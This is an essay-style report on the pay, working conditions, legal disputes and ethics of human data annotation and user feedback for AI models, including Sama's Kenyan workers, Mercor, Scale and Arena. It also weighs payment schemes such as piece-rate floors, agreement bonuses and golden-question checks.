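Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) collected pay data from a larger group for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. Three academics worked with five members of the African Content Moderators Union, who helped write the questionnaire and sent it to their network. Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, including 34 who earned between $251 and $500. (The paper's figure is 42, apparently because it left out the five who earned under $100.) Average earnings in Kenya are $590 a month.

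Of the 81 participants, 78 had been content moderators, who decide whether posts break a site's rules. Although 18 of them had also labelled data, most participants were not preference annotators. Nearly all those who gave a location were in Kenya, and 83% were out of work at the time. Pidoux and colleagues do not claim that the group is representative.

They also mapped the industry, using company websites and what workers knew about their employers. They found 17 firms that use African workers for moderation or annotation, with operations in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Six of the firms have their headquarters in Africa and five in North America, and the clients are mainly American and European. The workers' knowledge was essential because some firms describe the work only as "call centre services" or change their names. However, the survey can't show what annotators earn in the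 other 40 or so countries.

At the other end of the market, AI labs pay Mercor an estimated $60 to $200 for an hour of a doctor's or lawyer's time. When Mercor announced a funding round in October 2025, it said its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average, roughly 65 times what Grace earned.

Mercor also said it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 people. That comes to about $50 a day each, or 35 minutes of work at $85 an hour. Presumably some people were working full days and many others had no work. A lawyer who sees an advert for a high rate should ask how many hours of work are available.

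| Worker | Reported pay | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Expert working through Mercor | Over $85 an hour | Company average, 2025 |
| Full-time US data employee | $21 an hour | AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey |
| Part-time US data employee | $14.60 an hour | The same survey |
| Sama worker in Nairobi | About $1.31 an hour | One salary, at 22 shifts a month |
| Platform worker in Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | One worker |

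Average hourly pay across these markets would not reflect what any worker earns. If a platform pays ten lawyers $100 an hour and 90 annotators $2 an hour, the average is $11.80. Hiring ten more lawyers at the same rate would lift it to over $19 without raising anyone's pay. An assessor should ask for the median in each country and type of work, along with the lowest rate.

Skill explains some of the gap, since few people can check a legal argument, but not all of it. Silva reports that Fairwork, a research project that scores labour platforms, surveyed online workers around the world and found much worse conditions in poorer countries, even when workers had the same client and tasks and performed as well or better. Employers pay what they must to attract people locally, and many of the moderators in Kenya had few better offers despite their university degrees.

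### What the client pays and what the worker gets

The best-documented comparison between what a client pays and what annotators earn comes from Sama's work for OpenAI. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The workers therefore received 11–16% of the contract rate.

Sama said that the $12.50 also covered its offices and equipment, benefits, and the pay of quality checkers and team leaders. Take-home pay is also lower than the cost of employing someone, because tax comes out first. Still, OpenAI could have doubled the workers' pay for about $2 more an hour, raising its bill by about 16%.

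Surge, Scale and Mercor are harder to assess. Press reports put 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion for Surge and $870 million for Scale, but revenue doesn't show how much reached annotators. For Mercor, figures are available for both what labs pay and what experts earn, but they come from different sources and cover different mixes of people, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a reliable margin.

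A longer chain of intermediaries usually leaves less for the annotator. Thomson Reuters quotes a human rights adviser who says that outsourcing firms, subcontractors and platforms all take fees or margins. If a client pays $30 an hour, the platform keeps 30% and a staffing firm keeps 25% of what remains, the annotator gets $15.75. If both companies hold to their percentages, giving the annotator another dollar costs the client about $1.90. A client that wants its money to reach annotators should therefore check their payslips, because paying a high price doesn't guarantee that annotators are paid well.

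### How companies control the work

Secrecy agreements protect the unreleased models and confidential prompts that annotators see, but they can also stop people from comparing wages or reporting bad treatment. Among the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about problems at work, 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up. A narrower agreement could protect the model and leave people free to discuss pay and hours.

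Amazon checks the security of the annotation companies it recommends to cloud customers and whether their staff sign secrecy agreements, but Silva found no sign that it checks their working conditions.

Secrecy can also keep workers from knowing who employs them. Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks didn't know that Scale owned it, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. Brookings adds that such platforms often lack a clear way to dispute a decision. A worker who doesn't know who owns the platform will struggle to take a complaint any further.

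Contractor status lets a company treat each task as a separate sale. Scale told Silva that its Remotasks contributors are independent contractors who choose when and how much they work, and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. On such platforms, payment can depend on whether the client approves the work, so annotators may go unpaid if an instruction was unclear.

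**Quality scores** are necessary in some form because developers can't use answers from people who click at random. But the scores often determine who gets the next task. Kings Korodi of Techworker Community Africa, a Nairobi advocacy group, told Arends that accuracy scores and automated task allocation affect workers' income and whether they keep their jobs. Workers with lower scores get fewer tasks and spend more time waiting, which cuts their real hourly pay even if the rate stays the same.

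Scoring also affects the feedback itself. If a platform scores annotators by how often they agree with others, an annotator who thinks the tenant's thorough letter is better, but expects most people to choose the short one, has a reason to click the short one. The developer then gets a guess about the majority instead of an honest opinion, and the high agreement makes the data look good. Such guessing may be acceptable when the annotator's job is to apply company policy, but it ruins evidence about what people prefer.

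An assessor can check whether annotators see their scores and the reasons for them, whether a person reviews appeals, and how much time the tasks allow. More than half of the US workers with an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

**Removal** can be immediate. Grace said that Meta emptied the team's task queues on the night a Swedish newspaper published an exposé about its AI glasses. Short contracts also make workers easy to remove, and workers who need frequent renewals have good reason not to complain. Of the 63 workers who told Pidoux and colleagues how long their contracts were, 15 had contracts of under three months, and 14 of those had worked for Sama.

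A new dispute in Europe concerns **monitoring**. On 27 October 2026, Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* reported that the privacy group noyb was filing complaints against Scale over how its Outlier platform tracks 900,000 workers. Its headline describes the accusation as spying. These are allegations, and a complaint only asks a regulator to investigate them.

Platforms have reasons to monitor remote work. They pay some people by the hour without seeing them, and an annotator could rent out an account or have a chatbot make the judgements a person is being paid to make. Checking the work itself for these problems is less intrusive than recording everything on someone's home computer. Whether a monitoring tool goes too far depends on what it records, whether it keeps running outside paid tasks and who can see the results.

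### Workers who want to keep the job

Many US respondents wanted to stay in data work if pay and conditions improved. They liked working from home and choosing their hours, and some had few alternatives. One contractor on Google projects moved to online work to avoid another COVID infection after catching it three times at an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time. Others needed to fit work around illness or caring for relatives. A Telus worker said the job "could be perfect" if the company dealt with a few problems.

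These accounts make it harder to judge the work by wages alone. Someone who turns down $18 an hour in a shop for $15 at home may have made a good choice, and a rule forcing every annotator onto fixed shifts would harm that person. But the flexibility has limits. An annotator who has to watch an empty queue for eight hours a week isn't free during those hours. Although 34% of respondents reported a disability, only three of the 42 people covered by a follow-up result had any accommodation at work.

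Most of the complaints are about practices that flexible work doesn't require. A platform can let people choose their hours and still pay for mandatory training, explain low scores and give notice before a project ends. Unpredictable client demand is a better excuse for unpaid waiting, but platforms could reduce it by admitting fewer people to each project or telling them in advance when tasks will arrive.

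### Pay claims against the platforms

Former contractors sued Scale in California in December 2024 and January 2025, arguing that it had wrongly classified them as independent contractors and underpaid them. Surge faced a similar suit in May 2025. That same month, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale's pay practices. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* repeats the accusation that Scale was "engaging in wage theft".

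None of this settles whether the platforms broke the law. A lawsuit is an accusation, and an agency can drop an investigation without clearing the company. A case can also settle without a finding either way, so an assessor should look up the court record before citing a case. Some workers may find it hard to sue. Silva cites a 2024 Intercept Brasil report that a platform used by Google had required workers to give up their right to collective legal action.

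### Sama, from ChatGPT to liquidation

Sama called itself an "ethical AI company". In late 2021 and early 2022, its Kenyan staff read and labelled passages describing violence and abuse. OpenAI used the labelled passages to help ChatGPT's systems recognise such material. This safety labelling differs from choosing the better of two letters.

Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta. In 2022 a former moderator sued both companies over low pay and poor mental health support. Sama then left the moderation business and made its moderators redundant in early 2023, and about 185 of them sued. They alleged, among other things, that Meta had told Majorel, which took over the work, not to hire anyone from Sama.

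Much of the case so far has been about whether Meta can be sued in Kenya. A judge ruled in April 2023 that the labour court could hear the case. DW's *Kenya* (2023) reports that mediation collapsed that October after the moderators rejected an offer as too low, and that in December the court found Meta was not in contempt for failing to pay them. *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* (Musambi, 2024) reports that Meta lost its appeal over jurisdiction in September 2024. By then the moderators were seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each.

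Meanwhile Sama kept labelling data for Meta's AI products, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). On 16 April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the work. Grace and several colleagues blamed the exposé about Meta's glasses and said managers had searched for whoever leaked the information. Sama offered counselling, but Grace didn't trust counsellors who had lunch with senior managers.

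On 9 November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. The report relies on a letter to creditors that TIME had reviewed, so its details deserve more caution than the layoffs, which Sama announced itself.

Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes another suit, brought by 30 people for about $28 million. A week after the liquidation news, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) covered a statement by the Oversight Lab, a human rights group that wants compensation for the workers and tighter rules for outsourcing. The group argues that workers are left to pursue claims against a contractor while the client keeps the benefit.

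Sama's closure strengthens that argument. If a court orders a company in liquidation to pay its workers, they share whatever is left with its other creditors. An outsourcing company may own little beyond computers and office furniture, so the workers could win their whole case and still receive very little. A claim for $1.6 billion therefore makes sense only against Meta.

A contractor with few assets can have too little reason to prevent harm in the first place. Suppose better support for moderators would cost a contractor $500,000 and prevent $2 million of harm. If the contractor has only $200,000 to lose in a lawsuit, skipping the support is cheaper, even if it expects to be sued and lose. Legal economists call such a company "judgment-proof". A client with billions has much more to lose, so making it liable would give it a reason to pay for the support, or at least to choose a contractor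 that provides it.

Making clients liable can also hurt workers. A client that faces large claims in Kenya may send its next contract elsewhere, along with outsourcing jobs that the Kenyan government wants. But keeping clients free of liability didn't protect the jobs at Sama, since Meta ended its contract before any court had decided whether it owed the moderators anything. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to Sama's closure, because the company had lost a major contract seven months earlier. Still, the closure shows that an annotator whose only claim is against the contractor depends on the contractor surviving.

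### Whether strain changes the labels

Poor conditions might also damage the feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressed or exhausted annotators may prefer different answers than they would when rested. A reward model trained on their choices would then partly reflect their working conditions.

The idea changes the usual account of a preference only slightly, by making the probability that someone prefers answer A depend on their state. The reward model learns from the average over all the states in the data. Suppose annotators would choose the tenant's thorough letter 60% of the time when rested, but 40% of the time when tired because it takes longer to read.

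| Judgements made while tired | Share choosing the thorough letter | How often the finished model writes it (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 30% | 54% | 83% |
| 60% | 48% | 31% |

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of 100 tenants. Collecting ten times as many judgements under the same conditions wouldn't help, because the average would stay the same. Measuring agreement might not reveal the problem either, since the judgements of annotators on the same bad shift would tend to move in the same direction.

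Nobody has yet shown that this happens in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for testing them, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labelling. In Kenya, 54 of the 63 workers surveyed by Pidoux and colleagues reported high emotional stress, but nearly all were moderators. Strain could carry over if the same people move between disturbing material and ordinary comparisons, or the comparisons could themselves be stressful. The US workers' complaints about short time limits are more relevant, but they show only that people felt rushed, not how this affected the answers they chose.

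Labour platforms could test fairly cheaply whether long shifts or earlier safety labelling change how annotators judge answers. They could show the same annotators the same pairs of answers at the start of one shift and the end of another, in random order and enough days apart for people to forget their first choice. They could also randomly assign annotators to either safety labelling or a dull but harmless task, then compare the two groups' later judgements. Outsiders usually can't do this, because public datasets seldom record how long an annotator had been working or what they had seen that day.

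## Deciding whether the exchange is unfair

Deciding whether picking the shorter letter was work doesn't tell us whether the company treated the tenant fairly. Critics of AI companies often argue that the companies exploit users because giving feedback is work and users do it for nothing. But someone who volunteers at a food bank also works for nothing, and usually nobody has wronged them. A seller can even take advantage of someone who does no work for them, for example by charging a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water.

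### Whether giving feedback is labour

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known economic case for treating user data as labour. Companies usually treat this data as capital that they create themselves by observing willing people. The paper describes data, on this view, as the "natural exhaust from consumption" (quoted in Newport, *On Seriously Rethinking the Digital Economy*). It argues that treating data as capital gives people little reason to supply better data, distributes the gains unequally and feeds fears about automation.

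Lanier and Weyl, in *Should we treat data as labor?*, a commentary on the same proposal, add that labour brings respect and meaning, and that people work better when rewarded. Payment may improve feedback too. A tenant who expected to be paid might explain that the thorough letter was too long, which would be far more useful than a click. But they might also rate letters all day without reading them. Lanier and Weyl admit that it is unclear how a "minimum data wage" would apply to work that people enjoy. Newport likes the idea but doubts that a class of well-paid data workers is feasible.

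Kim and Vincent ask in *Are We Horses?* (2026) whether platforms treat users like horses that leave manure behind, or like workers who help to create value. They argue that scrolling, clicking and solving reCAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) can be a "thin form of labor". They care less about who owns the data than about whether the terms are fair, and they draw on the law of unconscionable contracts, which courts may refuse to enforce because they are so one-sided. They suggest in their abstract that users might gain "modest forms of bargaining power". That is easier to defend than Vincent's broader claim in a university news article, Miller's *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, that users could reshape the digital economy by withholding data together.

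Some people do this work without knowing it. *Hidden humans* (2023), a study from the universities of Auckland and Otago, calls them "unwitting labourers" and describes how reCAPTCHA asked people to type distorted words to prove they were human. The system already had the answers for some words and used people's answers for the rest to digitise books. By 2007 it was collecting 60 million entries a day. When a user sued Google over the unpaid typing, in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google* (2016), a US court rejected the claim, partly because no reasonable user would have expected payment. This reasoning is a little circular, since people rarely expect payment for things that companies have never paid for.

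The label fits implicit feedback best. A tenant who asks the chatbot for a shorter letter doesn't realise that the request is also feedback, whereas a tenant who presses thumbs-up at least knows they are giving a judgement.

### By-product, play or upkeep

The simplest objection is that feedback is a by-product. The tenant wanted a letter, and would have asked for a shorter one whether or not anyone trained on the request. Companies that earn money from data go further and regard it as property they create by providing a service, according to *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022). Some Marxists also doubt that data has value on its own. A 2025 article on the *Big Data & Society* blog argues that data a company has only collected and stored isn't yet a raw material with value, because nobody has worked on it.

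*Data Leverage* (2020) partly answers the by-product argument by citing feminist scholars who compare the hidden labour behind data with housework, which people undervalue because they don't see it. An activity can be part of ordinary life and still be work. The argument is also weak when the chatbot offers two drafts, because the tenant needed only one letter and the company produced the second to learn from the tenant's choice.

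Feedback may also be closer to **play**. Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, imagines an investment analyst who is playing *Call of Duty* when the family calls them to dinner. The analyst can't reasonably claim to be busy, but a professional player practising the same moves can, because we let work take priority over other activities in a way we don't let games. By this standard, most data contributions aren't labour, since they take little effort and nobody would put them ahead of dinner. Jonker accepts that paid work on RLHF is labour.

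A third possibility is that feedback is a small act of **upkeep**. Shoppers return their trolleys without thinking of it as working for the supermarket, even though it owns the trolleys and the habit saves it money. Pressing thumbs-down on a wrong answer can be much the same. But shoppers would feel differently if the supermarket sold a record of where everyone left their trolleys, and the comparison doesn't hold for someone who spends hours a week rating answers.

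Jonker thinks the everyday idea of work explains why many people find "data as labour" implausible, but that a better reason to treat data like labour is that internet users, like workers, bargain from a weak position. Labour law exists largely because workers are in that position. Most people need a wage, an employer can usually manage without any one of them, and employment contracts leave the employer a lot of discretion. Similarly, nearly all internet users hand over data, no platform needs any particular user, and platforms keep the data for purposes they may not have thought of yet.

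Comparing users to workers is less convincing for ratings, because users lose nothing if they stop pressing thumbs-up, while workers who stop working lose their income. The comparison is more convincing for stored chats, which people can't avoid producing if they use the product.

Jonker also disagrees with Lanier and Weyl about why users are in a weak position. They blame monopsony, a market with so few buyers that the buyers can hold prices down. Jonker argues that even if many platforms competed, no platform would have to fear losing any one user. If Jonker is right, breaking up the largest AI companies wouldn't give the tenant much more bargaining power.

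### What people in New Zealand made of the idea

*Hidden humans* asked people whether using a platform is work when the company trains AI on the results. The researchers interviewed six experts in fields such as data science and consumer rights, then held two full-day workshops in 2022, in Auckland and Wellington, with about 20 people at each. In one exercise, participants acted as a recommendation system and ranked videos for fictional users, while the researchers gave them more and more data until they couldn't cope. In another, they mapped the people behind services such as Netflix and Facebook.

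Participants disagreed about whether giving feedback was work. Some thought it certainly was, some thought it depended on the purpose of the task, and others thought it wasn't if it didn't feel like work. Those with a legal or policy background said it didn't meet the legal definition. New Zealand courts can ask whether a person's work is part of an organisation's daily operations and whether the organisation controls what they do. The researchers see elements of both in platform use but doubt that an individual user would win in court.

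The best argument that giving feedback is work came from some participants who said that users are working if they produce data a company would otherwise pay crowdworkers to produce. The tenant's choice between two letters meets this condition, since annotators are paid to make the same choice. But a hotel guest who carries their own suitcase also replaces a paid porter, and we don't usually say that the guest works for the hotel.

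Some participants objected more to the secrecy than to the lack of pay, and many thought that putting a figure on the financial harm missed the moral point. They also noted that poorer people have less freedom to refuse. A wealthy person can pay to avoid a service that collects data, while a poorer person needs the supermarket loyalty card to save money on bread.

The study was small and its participants weren't typical. The researchers looked for people who had already engaged with digital issues, and told interviewees about the "work" hypothesis before asking for their views. They acknowledge the risk of groupthink and too little Māori representation. The workshops also weren't about chatbots. Still, even this group was split after a day's discussion, so a developer or campaigner shouldn't expect the public to agree that a thumbs-up is labour.

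### How a voluntary deal can be unfair

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The victim may have agreed to the deal and gained from it. For example, a hiker who is overcharged for water may be much better off than without it, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

It is harder to say what makes a price fair. Requiring an equal split of the gains gives the wrong answer in the hiker's case. If the hiker values their life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, they get 99.9% of the gains, and by that standard the seller seems to be the victim. So a user getting far more out of a chatbot than the company gets out of the user doesn't show that the deal is fair.

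The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a different standard, the price people would agree on in a competitive market where neither side could exploit the other's ignorance or desperation. This test is useful for feedback. A fully informed tenant under no pressure might well give a click for free, but might want something in return for a conversation about their rent arrears, or refuse to share it at any price. Critics point out, though, that knowing more than the other side isn't always unfair.

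Some philosophers think exploitation also requires a certain attitude. In Benjamin Ferguson's version, the exploiter either believes that their gains wrong the other person or ought to believe it. So a client in a long supply chain can't use ignorance of its annotators' pay as an excuse if it should have asked.

Most accounts of exploitation rest on a more basic assumption, that unfairness is what makes it wrong. Ferguson has since argued, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, that this assumption "cannot be sustained". The debate isn't over, so an assessor has good reason not to base the whole case on price.

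### Testing the companies' defences

**Users already get a valuable service.** The tenant got a decent letter, perhaps for free. But users who never rate anything get the same help, so it is odd to call the letter payment for the click, and subscribers have already paid for the service. A stronger defence is that users are under no pressure. The water seller profits because the hiker can't walk away, whereas the tenant can ignore the thumbs-up button and still get the letter. If the company explains what the button does and lets people refuse without losing the service, it is hard to see whom it is exploiting. If it takes a conversation from someone who has opted out, the quality of the letter is irrelevant, because helping someone doesn't give the company permission to use their private correspondence.

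The defence that each person's input is worth very little works against a single user who asks the company for payment, but not against a large group asking for a share. Early 20th-century economists held that workers are exploited if they are paid less than they add to output. By that standard, tenants A and B deserve nothing, because they taught the model the same thing and either one would have been enough. Yet together they bring in $60. The standard also implies that people doing identical tasks deserve different pay depending on how many others are doing them.

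The argument that one conversation is worth almost nothing also undermines the feedback exception, because if it is right, the company would lose almost nothing by respecting a user's opt-out. The company could answer that the conversations add up to something valuable, but the users' claims would then add up in the same way.

**Annotators prefer the job to their alternatives.** Philosophers call the strongest version of this argument the non-worseness claim. A company is free not to hire anyone in Nairobi, and people there who take its jobs are better off than if it had stayed away. The claim is that hiring them therefore can't be morally worse than not hiring them.

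Most philosophers who study exploitation are sceptical of this argument because it compares a bad deal only with no deal. In the encyclopedia's example, an employee's work is worth $10 an hour to an employer, and the employee needs $2 an hour to survive. If the employer pays $3, both gain, but the employer takes $7 of the $8 surplus. The employee's willingness to accept $3 shows that they have no better offer, and they would accept $6 more willingly.

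Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters why a worker's alternatives are so poor. Hillel Steiner thinks low pay is exploitative only if it results from an earlier injustice, such as someone having wrongly deprived the worker of other jobs. Robert Goodin thinks that pressing your advantage over a vulnerable person is wrong whatever made them vulnerable. If Steiner is right, an assessor would need to know a good deal about Kenya's economic history before judging a wage in Nairobi. Goodin's view is easier to apply, though it may imply that a lot of ordinary hiring is wrong.

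The defence is still a reasonable argument against banning the work, because a ban would take away the annotators' best option without giving them a better one. But it is a poor argument against paying them more or telling them why their work has stopped, unless these changes would cost so much that the client would move the jobs elsewhere.

The defence that everyone gains from better models is partly true. A tenant who benefits from other people's ratings has a reason to contribute a few, since it seems unfair to enjoy the results of a shared effort and never help. But the landlord's letters improve too, and the landlord may never have rated anything. A benefit that goes to everyone doesn't repay the people who did the work, and it may not even reach them. Grace, the Sama worker in Nairobi, earned about $230 a month, so a $20 chatbot subscription would have cost almost 9% of her monthly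 pay. The defence is strongest when the improved model is free or its weights are public, and weakest when the contributors can't afford the product.

### Four complaints that need different remedies

People who call a feedback arrangement exploitative may mean that the price is unfair, that contributors didn't properly consent, that the company has too much power over them, or that nobody recognises their work. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

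An **unfair price** calls for more money or a better service in return, but payment alone can't fix a **lack of consent**. An article from the technology-ethics institute IEET gives a hypothetical example of each problem. Someone who knowingly takes a badly paid job may have given valid consent, but needs a raise. A woman who wakes up to find that the government has entered her in a lottery and she has won has gained a lot from something she never agreed to. Similarly, if the company sent the tenant $5 after training on a conversation they had asked it not to use, it would still have ignored their refusal. The tenant needed clear notice and a refusal that the company respected.

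**Domination** means being subject to someone's power to interfere with your life as they please, even if they haven't used it yet. An annotator with a kind manager is still dominated if the manager can end their income tomorrow without giving a reason. Higher pay can make this worse, because the annotator has more to lose. The remedy is to limit the manager's power, for example by requiring notice, reasons and an independent appeal. The freedom to quit or complain may not be enough. Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argues that neither quitting nor complaining can deal with the deeper imbalances of power in work managed by AI.

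The complaint about a **lack of recognition** is that people treat the finished system as if it had made itself. Joan Kinyua, the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute that the usual talk of "human capital" makes data workers invisible. Developers could acknowledge them publicly and let them list the work on their CVs. But recognition costs a company little, so the company may offer it in place of something more expensive. Thanking an annotator in a research paper doesn't raise their pay if they earn $1.31 an hour. The Social Science Research Council's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* repeats the researcher Noopur Raval's question about what happens to workers once people finally see them.

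### A user, a voter and an annotator

| | Price | Consent | Domination | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User pressing thumbs-up, training on** | Fair for a click | Adequate if the notice is clear | Slight | Minor complaint |
| **User pressing thumbs-up after opting out** | Fair for a click | Weak | Slight | Minor complaint |
| **Unpaid voter on Arena** | Fair for most individuals, doubtful for heavy voters and the group | Good, with some doubt about early votes | Slight | Moderate complaint |
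| **Annotator removable without explanation** | Depends on real hourly pay | Depends on what they knew and their alternatives | Serious | Often a serious complaint |

The user has the weakest claim to payment. A click takes a second, there is no penalty for refusing, and the user came for something else. If training is on and the company has explained this clearly, there is no good reason to call the exchange exploitative. If the user has opted out of training, the problem is lack of consent, which payment would not fix but an extra question on the screen could.

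Voters on Arena can learn more about the terms of their exchange than most chatbot users can about theirs, and they can leave at any time. Many also get free access worth more than an equal share of Arena's revenue, so most individual voters aren't obviously underpaid. As a group, voters have a stronger case that the exchange is unfair, because Arena depends on them and they have no say in how it uses what they produce.

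Early voters have a separate complaint. They agreed to help a university research project, and that consent doesn't clearly extend to the company it became. They cast under 4% of all the votes, but their votes helped build the reputation the company now sells. Someone who voted to support public research might care less about being paid than about Arena continuing to publish the data.

An annotator can have a serious complaint even if the pay is excellent. Suppose a lawyer earns $85 an hour on a platform that can close their account without explanation. The platform asks them to do four hours of unpaid training, and they agree because they are afraid of losing future work. The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis would call this exploitation, because the platform profits from the lawyer's fear of its power. Other philosophers reply that using someone's weakness is wrong only if the resulting deal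 is unfair. They would probably object here too, since the platform gets four hours of the lawyer's time for nothing.

An annotator in Nairobi may face the same power while earning little and having few other job options. Raising their wage to $5 an hour would fix much of the pay problem, but they could still find their task queue empty one night, as Grace did, and have nobody to ask why.

Platforms are justified in withholding the details of a fraud check, because explaining exactly how they caught someone using a chatbot to do the work would show others how to avoid detection. That risk doesn't justify refusing to tell an annotator whether they lost the work because of suspected fraud, low scores or a cancelled contract, since only the first two give them anything to appeal against.

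## Choosing how to pay contributors or share the benefit

Payment can settle a complaint about price, but not one about consent, domination or recognition. Even for price, the form of payment matters because it determines who loses money if a task takes twice as long as expected or a model earns nothing.

| Scheme | Who benefits | Basis | Who bears the risk | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hourly wage** | Annotators | Time worked | The developer, if work is slow or poor | Unpaid waiting and training lower the real rate |
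| **Payment per item** | Annotators | Tasks finished | The annotator, if a task runs long | People rush |
| **Quality bonus** | Annotators who pass a check | A score | The annotator, if the check is wrong | It can punish honest disagreement |
| **Royalty** | Contributors with a recorded share | Future revenue | The contributor, if the model earns little | Long waits, and disputes over which revenue counts |
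| **Equal dividend** | Every contributor | Votes or heads | Contributors, since the fund shrinks with revenue | Tiny sums, payment costs, fake accounts |
| **Service credits** | People who use the product | Ratings given, or a negotiated deal | The contributor, if the product gets worse or dearer | Credits don't pay rent, and they tie people to one company |
| **Open release** | Anyone able to use the data | None | Contributors, if the data exposes them | The largest firms can use it too |

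An annotator who lives on the work needs money soon and in predictable amounts. A tenant who rates one letter a month doesn't.

### Putting a floor under piecework

A wage and a piece rate can be combined. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents persuade and deceive one another, researchers hired 247 people through Prolific to check transcripts. They paid £3, £5 or £8 per transcript, depending on its length, and added a bonus when the pay for a submission came to less than £12.71 an hour, the UK's National Living Wage.

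The transcripts took between 10 and 40 minutes. Someone who spent 40 minutes on an £8 transcript would have earned £12 an hour, so the researchers would have owed another 47p. Fast readers keep the full fee, and the buyer adds to it when a task runs long, which removes much of the pressure to skim.

The pay floor covered only annotation time, so hours spent looking for work would still go unpaid. A platform would also need to limit how long a task could stay open, or people could collect top-ups while not working. With those two changes, this is a good default for routine annotation.

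### Bonuses for agreeing with other people

Developers also want to reward care, but they can't observe it directly. The cheapest substitute is to reward agreement with other annotators. *CMHG* (2025), a dataset of headlines in minority languages of China, had several annotators score how well each headline matched its article. An annotator earned 0.25 yuan for scoring on the same side as the majority, and another 0.25 yuan for also staying within 1.5 points of the average score. The researchers discarded scores more than 2 points from the majority. An annotator who spotted a mismatch that everyone else had missed could therefore lose the bonus and have the correct score discarded.

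The incentive to lie about matters of taste is easy to calculate. Suppose annotators split 60–40 between the short letter and the thorough one, as in the earlier example, and a platform pays a 10-cent bonus to anyone who sides with the majority of seven other annotators. If those seven answer honestly, the short letter wins their vote 71% of the time.

| An annotator who prefers the thorough letter | Expected bonus |
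|---|---|
| Says so | 2.9 cents |
| Picks the short one | 7.1 cents |

Answering honestly over 200 such pairs costs this annotator about $8.40. If everyone in the minority works this out, the data will show unanimous support for short letters. The developer then wouldn't know that some people want thorough letters, so it couldn't offer them.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, concludes that workers in precarious jobs put compliance with the client ahead of their honest view to avoid losing money. This is an interpretation of the literature and doesn't measure how often it happens, but one would expect it from the payment rule.

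There is a case for checking agreement, though. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in the first two batches was 0.746 and 0.710, well below the expected 0.7975. The researchers looked at the work and found that several prolific workers were labelling posts without reading them. All the workers had needed an approval rating of at least 98%, but clients on the site often avoid rejecting bad work for fear of bad reviews.

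The researchers scored each worker by how often they matched the majority of the other seven people labelling the same post, removed the careless workers and had the posts labelled again. Agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. Removing people who disagree will always raise agreement, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem, and the manual inspection is better evidence. The question of what a post says about Brexit also has something close to a right answer, unlike a preference between two letters.

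The economists Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) propose a subtler payment scheme in *Carrot and Stick*, using three items and three people. Suppose you say that letter A beats letter B. The scheme checks your answer against those of one person who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. You gain if the first said that C beats B, and lose if the second said that C beats A. If A really is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty pays best when everyone else is honest. The scheme works without anyone knowing the right answer.

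The proof assumes that people have broadly similar tastes. The researchers tested the payments on sushi rankings from 249 women of similar age from one part of Japan, whom they chose partly to fit that assumption. Just over three quarters of them would have earned a positive payment for honest answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Even in this group, nearly a quarter would have earned nothing or lost money by being honest. Chen and colleagues note that someone who loves new gadgets may do better by lying if their pay depends on two people who distrust new gadgets.

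*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) looks for a rule that, over many rounds, gives honest workers more influence or pay than those who misreport. Extra influence might appeal to a tenants' union that cares how the model behaves, but it doesn't help an annotator who needs money for rent.

### What checks with known answers can detect

Another option is to include questions whose answers the developer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out two requirements. The answer must be nearly certain, since a wrong answer to a 50–50 question is no evidence of carelessness. The question must also look like all the others, or annotators will concentrate on the checks and put less effort into the rest.

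They tested the second requirement on 90 annotators from Prolific. Some checks were ordinary comparisons with a clear winner, and others were obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking checks better separated people who did well on the remaining questions from those who did badly.

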